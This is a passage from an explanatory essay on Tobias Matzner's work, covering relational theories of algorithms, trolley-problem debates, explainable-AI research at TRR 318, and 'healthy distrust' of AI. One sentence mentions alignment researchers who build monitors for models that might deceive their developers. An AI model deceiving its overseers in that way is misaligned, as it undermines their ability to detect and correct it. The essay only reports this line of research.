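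Griessl thinks chatbots suit the theory very well. The same system can help a scientist write, answer a company's customers or become the subject of a public debate about jobs, and none of these functions is built into it. But chatbots are also a harder test of the theory than he suggests. When a company retrains its model, the scientist's writing aid and the customer service assistant both change at the same time. Describing each situation on its own would miss this shared dependence on the model. Matzner could answer the objection by counting the trained model among the concrete elements, but he would then have to concede that some elements matter in far more situations than others.

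### Who is in charge

The book's chapters on subjects and humans continue an older interest. In *The Human is Dead, Long Live the Algorithm!*, Matzner (2019) examines everyday systems that people called intelligent or autonomous although they were far from any substantial AI. His cases come from surveillance and architecture, and he uses films to show how people imagine such machines. He looks at "boundary practices", the ways people present humans and information technology as alike or as opposites.

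A firm that sells smart cameras, for example, has to present its software as similar enough to a human guard to take over the watching, but different enough to be worth buying, since guards get tired and have prejudices. Matzner argues that this mixture of likeness and difference maintains the dominance of the liberal subject, the independent individual who decides alone, even though handing decisions to such a system seems to make humans less central.

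Matzner (2019) gives a clear case in *Autonome Trolleys und andere Probleme* ("Autonomous Trolleys and Other Problems"), which he takes from Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman, who study autonomous weapons. They found that a strategy paper of the US defence department mixed two ideas of autonomy. In one, the weapon adapts and determines its own behaviour, and in the other it carries out a program under perfect human control. Mixing them creates an illusion of technically perfect war, in which responsible officers give orders and machines execute them exactly. This illusion leaves out the soldier who might have hesitated and makes the officer more of a liberal subject than any real officer ever was.

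Matzner finds the same pattern in debates about self-driving cars. Many concern "trolley problems", in which an accident is unavoidable and the car can only influence who dies. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the best-known version in 1967, in an essay on abortion. A tram is heading for five workers but could switch to a track with only one. She compared this with a judge who could prevent a riot that would kill five people by having an innocent man executed. Foot assumed that the tram should change tracks and that the judge must not sacrifice the man. She wanted to know why the two cases differ, so she left out uncertainty and the question of who is liable. Carmakers have to deal with both, because their cars rely on sensors and statistical predictions.

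Matzner also doubts that such dilemmas will occur often. Better reactions should make unavoidable accidents rarer, and simulations based on real crashes suggested that faster emergency braking could prevent up to half of them. In the remaining cases, the car would probably already be braking hard by the time a collision became certain, which makes precise steering difficult. Deliberately driving into a wall would require a special model trained on expensive artificial data, and that model would be dangerous if it switched on by mistake. The debate also leaves out issues that affect everyone on the road, such as who owns the infrastructure, whether cities will optimise streets for automated or human-driven traffic, who may use the data and who pays when the software fails.

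A real accident supports his last point. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It then dragged her about six metres, because the software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over. Nobody had to choose between one life and five, and the dispute that followed was about faulty software and what the company had told the authorities.

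His more original criticism is of what he calls "ethics as configuration". Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had also rejected the trolley analogy and proposed that manufacturers, regulators and road users should agree in advance on how cars behave in accidents. Matzner replies that this still treats ethics as settling the right answer beforehand and letting a machine carry it out. In his view, a tragic accident then becomes a problem with a correct solution, and people start to believe in ethically correct killing.

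The Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, shows where this can lead. It asked people whom a car should hit, with victims labelled as executives, homeless people, criminals, athletes or "large" people. Matzner points out that in any other setting, such a list would sound like a ranking of lives by value. He thinks people accept it here because they associate AI with classification. Yet a neural network would not recognise an "executive" in the way a person does, which is another example of the model gap.

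Nyholm and Smids can fairly answer that somebody has to program the car, and that a public agreement is better than a decision made by a manufacturer alone. Ordinary driving also distributes risk, for instance when a car passes closer to a cyclist to keep its distance from a lorry. Matzner doesn't deny this, since he wants a political debate about risk. But that debate must end in rules that engineers can write into software, and he doesn't explain how such rules would avoid being ethics as configuration.

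He later wrote with Paula Helm about "problematic Internet use", an umbrella term for repetitive, harmful habits with new media, which people often blame on the user (*Co-addictive human–machine configurations*, Helm and Matzner 2024). Psychiatrists mostly study the individual user and look for remedies there. Critics of technology blame the design of many apps, but warn against the idea that technology simply makes people addicted. Helm and Matzner want to combine these views. A teenager's habit of watching short videos late into the night, for example, develops through her interaction with the app. Each pause gives the app data about which clips hold her attention, and its next selection makes it harder for her to stop.

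Wiesböck and Wang (2026) cite them in an Austrian study of addictive platforms, when discussing how clinical categories shift attention from the platforms to individual users. This shift matters especially for young people.

### Choosing a description and finding someone responsible

Helm and Matzner aim for a "well-calibrated distribution of responsibilities". Calibration needs a scale, however, and a relational theory doesn't supply one by itself.

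Suppose the student with the 18 percent score fails the course and appeals. The software company points out that its product only matches text, which is not an accusation. The lecturer followed the department's threshold, and the department introduced it because it had too few staff to read every essay closely. All three descriptions are true, and radical situatedness provides no ranking of them. Matzner aims to connect technical detail with political concerns, which favours the description that includes the staffing, but a reader with other politics may reasonably prefer another.

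A more neutral test that fits his theory is to change a single element and see whether the result changes. If longer strings or a higher threshold would have cleared the student, an account that leaves them out is not good enough for the appeal. This test would rule out many convenient descriptions, including the company's. It wouldn't settle who owed the student better treatment, because many changes would have helped and some would have been unreasonable to expect.

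Some computer scientists would avoid the difficulty by using the word more strictly. A contributor to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM separates algorithms proper from systems that stand in for human judgment, and opposes attempts to merge the two. The writer argues that in many cases it is best not to use such systems at all. Matzner had taken the opposite position on the word in a 2018 essay, which Paderborn University lists as "The many meanings of 'algorithm' — and why we should use them all".

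The strict sense makes it possible to prove things about algorithms. Any method that sorts ten names by comparing two at a time, for example, needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, on any computer. A theory in which algorithms change with their situation has to accommodate results like this. Matzner could answer that the proof holds only for someone who has decided to count comparisons. The card sorter uses columns and pockets and never compares one card with another, so the limit doesn't apply to it. That is a good answer, but it shows that the strict definition and the relational account serve different purposes, and a programmer can use the first without accepting the second.

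Responsibility is harder, because a court needs a defendant. German road traffic law makes a car's keeper liable for injuries even without fault, and it requires insurance. An injured cyclist can therefore get compensation without anyone deciding what the car's algorithm really was. Matzner's approach is of little help to a judge applying such a rule. It is more useful to legislators deciding whether to place the burden on the owner, the manufacturer or the service operator, because they need to know what each could have changed.

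## What does he say about explaining and trusting AI?

People usually need an explanation of an automated decision before they can contest it. Matzner has worked on such explanations since 2021 at TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", a research centre run by Paderborn and Bielefeld universities and funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). The centre has more than 60 researchers from seven disciplines, according to Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*.

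The centre works on explainable AI (XAI), the methods and research meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A common XAI technique takes one decision, such as a refused loan, and estimates how much each piece of information contributed to it. The applicant might get a bar chart showing that her short time in her current job counted most against her. The researchers at TRR 318 doubt that such a chart explains much by itself.

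### Explaining takes two

They set out their approach in "Explanation as a Social Practice", a 20-author article that Paderborn University lists under 2021. The psycholinguist Katharina Rohlfing, the centre's spokesperson, is the first author, and Matzner is the fourth. They object that XAI researchers tend to treat an explanation as a finished package. A developer decides what needs explaining, describes the system accurately and hands over the description. Some developers adapt the description to the recipient's job or expertise, but only once, at the start.

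In their example, a machine learning system recommends an unusual combination of further training to a job seeker. She may want the system's reasons so that she can reject the advice, or she may want to know what to do next. After learning a little about the field, say health services, she may have questions that she could not have asked before. What needs explaining therefore becomes clear only during the conversation, and she helps to decide what it is, a process the authors call co-construction.

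It depends on two things people do in ordinary conversation. They watch each other for signs of understanding, which the authors call monitoring. In an experiment they cite, pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. People also give help pitched slightly above what the other person can manage alone and withdraw it later, which psychologists who study how adults teach children call scaffolding.

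The paper also sketches how a computer could do both. At time *t*, the recipient has a certain understanding of the matter, *C*(*t*), which the explainer cannot see. The explainer estimates it from the recipient's questions and reactions and compares this estimate, *M*(*t*), with what she should understand, *G*(*t*). The difference between the two guides the next step. The goal, *G*(*t*), also depends on time because it can change during the explanation.

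The authors concede that this sketch leaves out the social setting. A jobseeker whose adviser has ten minutes and can cut her benefits will ask different questions from someone trying the same system at home. The article covers such roles, resources and differences in power in a separate part. The authors also criticise transparency rules for relying on the idea of the liberal subject, as if information alone were enough for someone to make a decision. They warn against turning empowerment into another burden, a warning Matzner and others had already given about do-it-yourself data protection.

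Another gap in the sketch is that the explainer sets *G*. A bank could choose "she accepts the refusal" as the goal and use the same monitoring and scaffolding to reach it. Alpsancar addresses this danger in TRR 318's *Project B06*, warning that explanations could manipulate users or create acceptance for technology that is ethically or legally unacceptable.

### Two projects

Matzner has headed two of the centre's projects. In B03, he and the sociologist Ilona Horwath studied users, their roles and explanations in real settings. With colleagues, they wrote a 2022 conference paper on how lay users and algorithmic systems might construct explanations together. The centre's researchers interviewed people about the AI applications they used in everyday life, and asked whether and when users care about understanding AI. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, they found that users' needs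 for explanation are diverse and keep changing. This finding supports the 2021 article, though it would be useful to know how many people wanted no explanation.

B03 has probably ended or changed leaders. The DFG's *TRR 318* entry still listed it as current at the end of 2025. But the centre's second funding phase began in January 2026, and Paderborn's list of project heads for that phase includes Matzner but not Horwath.

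The other project, B06, started in 2023 and continues. Matzner heads it with Alpsancar, and it deals with the ethics of explainable AI.

### What an explanation is for

Many guidelines treat explainability as good in itself. Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024), in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, reply that it is only a means, so people have to ask what it is supposed to achieve and for whom. The project now distinguishes four kinds of purpose, which the Heinz Nixdorf Institute's *Research in Focus* lists as functional, economic, epistemic and ethical-political:

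- Developers have a functional purpose when they want to debug or improve a system. In one well-known case, researchers found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photos.
- A company has an economic purpose when it wants satisfied users. A household robot that suddenly turns round and leaves the room can seem creepy unless it tells people that it is going to charge its battery.
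- Scientists have an epistemic purpose when they use a model to learn about the world. If a program predicts which molecules will kill bacteria, a chemist wants to know which part of the molecule matters.
- Explanations serve an ethical-political purpose when they protect people's rights or meet legal requirements. A bank gives reasons for refusing a loan so that the applicant can contest the decision.

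*Explanation needs and ethical demands* (Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the economic and ethical purposes, because these arise once a system leaves the laboratory. What users want can differ from what ethics requires. The loan applicant may be content with a friendly message that her income is a little too low, but to contest the refusal she needs to know that the bank also counted a debt she has already repaid. If the bank tested its explanations only by asking customers whether they were satisfied, it might well choose the friendly message.

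The distinction also has legal consequences. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It tied this right to the ability to contest the decision, which is the ethical-political purpose. A developer looking for a bug might need the formula.

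The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that many low-risk systems don't need explanations. He also saw a contradiction in requiring explanations for high-risk systems, because people build them for areas where nobody knows which factors matter. Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi agree that not every system has to be explainable, but they reject dividing algorithms or decisions into those that need explaining and those that don't. They think explainability depends on the whole arrangement of people and technology, including whether anyone there actually gives explanations. This is close to Matzner's radical situatedness, and it has the same drawback for legislators, who have to write rules before knowing every situation. A list of high-risk uses that require explanations is crude, but companies can at least tell whether it covers them.

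The four purposes do not settle which one should prevail when they conflict, but the project's second phase may help by looking at organisations. According to the DFG's *Ethics and normativity of explainable AI (B06)*, media studies, Matzner's field, will clarify the organisational context. Philosophy will examine how explainable AI affects epistemic and civic virtues, roughly the habits that make someone a careful knower and a good citizen. The researchers will use scenarios from medicine, education and policing. A nurse, for instance, may get a perfectly clear explanation of a warning but be unable to act on it because only the doctor on duty may change the treatment. The team also wants to rework value sensitive design, a method for considering human values when designing technology, because it has so far neglected organisational conditions. Matzner, Alpsancar and the philosopher Wessel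 Reijers have written a chapter, "Explainability and AI Governance" (2025), after a 2024 conference contribution on explainability and civic virtue.

### Healthy distrust

An accurate explanation can give people a reason not to trust an AI system. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that this can be a good result, whereas much XAI research assumes that explanations should make people trust AI. Benjamin Paaßen, a computer scientist from Bielefeld, wrote the paper with Alpsancar, Matzner and Scharlau from Paderborn.

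Paaßen and colleagues criticise the programme of trustworthy AI, which lists the properties a system should have in order to deserve trust. The EU's guidelines, for example, set seven requirements, including human oversight, robustness, transparency and accountability. Paaßen and colleagues think such lists rest on an unspoken assumption that people will trust a system once it meets every item. Psychologists can study whether people really do, but whether they should is a separate question that cannot be settled with a checklist.

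Suppose a system estimates people's risk of a wide range of illnesses, and independent agencies have certified that it meets all kinds of requirements. A health insurer then uses it to raise a customer's premium or refuse to cover her. The authors give several reasons why she might be right to distrust it. The company earns more if the system overestimates risks, which is a reason for caution even if it never does so. She may not know enough about how the system produces the score. Or she may believe that a machine should never make such a high-stakes decision.

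Better certification could deal with some of this. Transparency is already on the EU's list, and an auditor could check for overestimated risks by comparing the scores with later illnesses. But a perfectly accurate score might be even worse for the customer, since the insurer would know exactly when to refuse her. No property of the system can remove the conflict between her interests and the insurer's.

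Paaßen and colleagues also count alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, among the approaches that focus on requirements for the system. That description fits much of the field. Some alignment researchers start from distrust and build monitors for models that might deceive their developers, but they distrust the model, whereas the customer has reason to distrust the company using it.

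Matzner and his co-authors define healthy distrust as a justified, careful stance towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. Someone can therefore distrust the insurer's use of the score but welcome the same score from a family doctor who uses it to plan check-ups. This distrust is partly rational and partly a feeling that something is not right. The authors reject the common view of trust and distrust as two ends of one scale, since a person can trust a system with the task it was built for and distrust it with anything else.

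Paaßen and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. But distrust also leads people to reject correct information, so the psychologist Ruth Mayo recommends pausing to check before believing or disbelieving. Paaßen and colleagues find this helpful but too limited, because it works badly for people who know little about the subject, and those people often need advice most. They also want healthy distrust to be a way for people to use their freedom and take a critical position, not just a state of mind.

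#### Who takes the risk

The authors use a distinction from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to explain why AI looks different depending on who is deciding. People take a *risk* when their own decision may lead to harm, while a *danger* comes from outside. A sixteenth-century sailor who chose to cross the Atlantic risked capture by pirates. For an enslaved man forced onto the same ship, the pirates were a danger. New technology can turn a danger into a risk. Since umbrellas became common, for example, anyone who leaves home without one risks getting wet.

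In the insurance case, the company takes a risk by using the scoring system, while the system is a danger to the customer. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so the authors conclude that, from his perspective, it makes no sense to expect people to trust an AI system that others use on them. As citizens, these people can still criticise the institutions that use it.

This fits a little awkwardly with the paper's main example of someone who distrusts, the insurer's customer. If "trust" is the wrong word for people in danger, "distrust" may be too. One possible answer is that she distrusts the insurer, because she can decide whether to sign its contract. But she only really has that choice if she can find another insurer that does not use such scores.

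#### What distrust relies on

Paaßen and colleagues argue that anyone who distrusts one thing has to trust something else, following Wittgenstein's view that nobody can doubt everything at once. A doctor trusts her own experience when she doubts an AI diagnosis because it does not match what she has seen in similar patients. A computer scientist without medical training might doubt the same diagnosis because of an artefact in the image. Even someone who reads the program's source code relies on hardware and on the tools that display the code. Whether distrust is healthy therefore depends on what the person trusts instead, which must relate in some way to what the technology does or is meant to do.

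That excludes someone who rejects a diagnosis because of an unrelated rumour, but it doesn't settle whose experience is reliable. In experiments on "algorithm aversion", people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often went back to human judgement, even when the program was more accurate. The doctor could be making the same error. A hospital would have to compare her record with the program's to find out, so the authors still need technical evaluation, though they are right that it isn't enough by itself.

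Not everyone is in a position to distrust AI, either. When a system works worse for people with dark skin, white users may never notice that they are trusting, for example, the choice of training data. Others encounter failures so regularly that they become normal. These people have good reason to distrust the system, even without technical knowledge. But each of them experiences the problem alone, and only a few NGOs and critical researchers put the cases together. Companies also keep their systems secret, and most people lack the time to study them.

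Even well-founded distrust may change little. An employee may have to follow the output because of workplace rules, and someone applying for welfare may have no other way to get the money. Often people can only do without a system or use it despite their distrust. Paaßen and colleagues therefore call healthy distrust a limited option and want institutions or regulators to act where it is too much to expect of individuals. They do see a use for it in human oversight, for example by the operator of a smart camera, because an overseer who never expects a failure has no reason to intervene.

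#### Two objections

The authors acknowledge that the term overlaps a good deal with existing ones, such as scepticism or epistemic vigilance, the alertness people show towards false information. They reply that these terms do not sufficiently cover feeling or the wish to assert one's autonomy against automation. They also chose a striking phrase on purpose, because AI research deals almost exclusively with trust and assumes that trust is desirable. This is a fair reason for a slogan, but a scientific concept also needs a way to tell healthy from unhealthy distrust in practice, which the authors leave to further research.

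The other objection is that distrust can delay useful systems, and since vague unease counts too, an institution might wait forever. They reply that for many current uses the delay is worth it. They point to past discrimination, data theft and surveillance, and to AI hype, which keeps producing questionable proposals. People need time to discuss a new use and to learn enough to make an informed decision. This is convincing for the insurer, whose customers lose little if it waits. But if a hospital postpones a program that finds tumours earlier, the delay will harm some patients. Their approach is to judge each use in its setting, so the acceptable delay should vary too. They do not say how long a delay may last or who should end it.

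### Advice to the public

Matzner has also advised policymakers and journalists on these subjects. He contributed to two papers from the Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network on AI that the German research ministry set up in 2017. A 2019 white paper, written with Susanne Beck, Armin Grunwald and Kai Jacob, covers discrimination by AI and possible remedies. The 2020 "Ethik-Briefing", written with Jessica Heesen, Grunwald and Alexander Roßnagel, is a guide to developing and using AI systems responsibly.

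Matzner has commented for the Science Media Center on how accurately algorithms predict whether offenders will commit new crimes, on software that assesses job applicants, and on the EU's plans to regulate AI. He has also commented on upload filters, Facebook's suicide prevention, and the final report of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Defendants and job applicants rarely choose the software that assesses them, so they face what Luhmann calls a danger. The EU's AI Act now treats hiring software as high-risk, along with many systems police use to assess the risk of reoffending.

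None of the titles on Paderborn University's list of his publications mentions catastrophic risk from AI.
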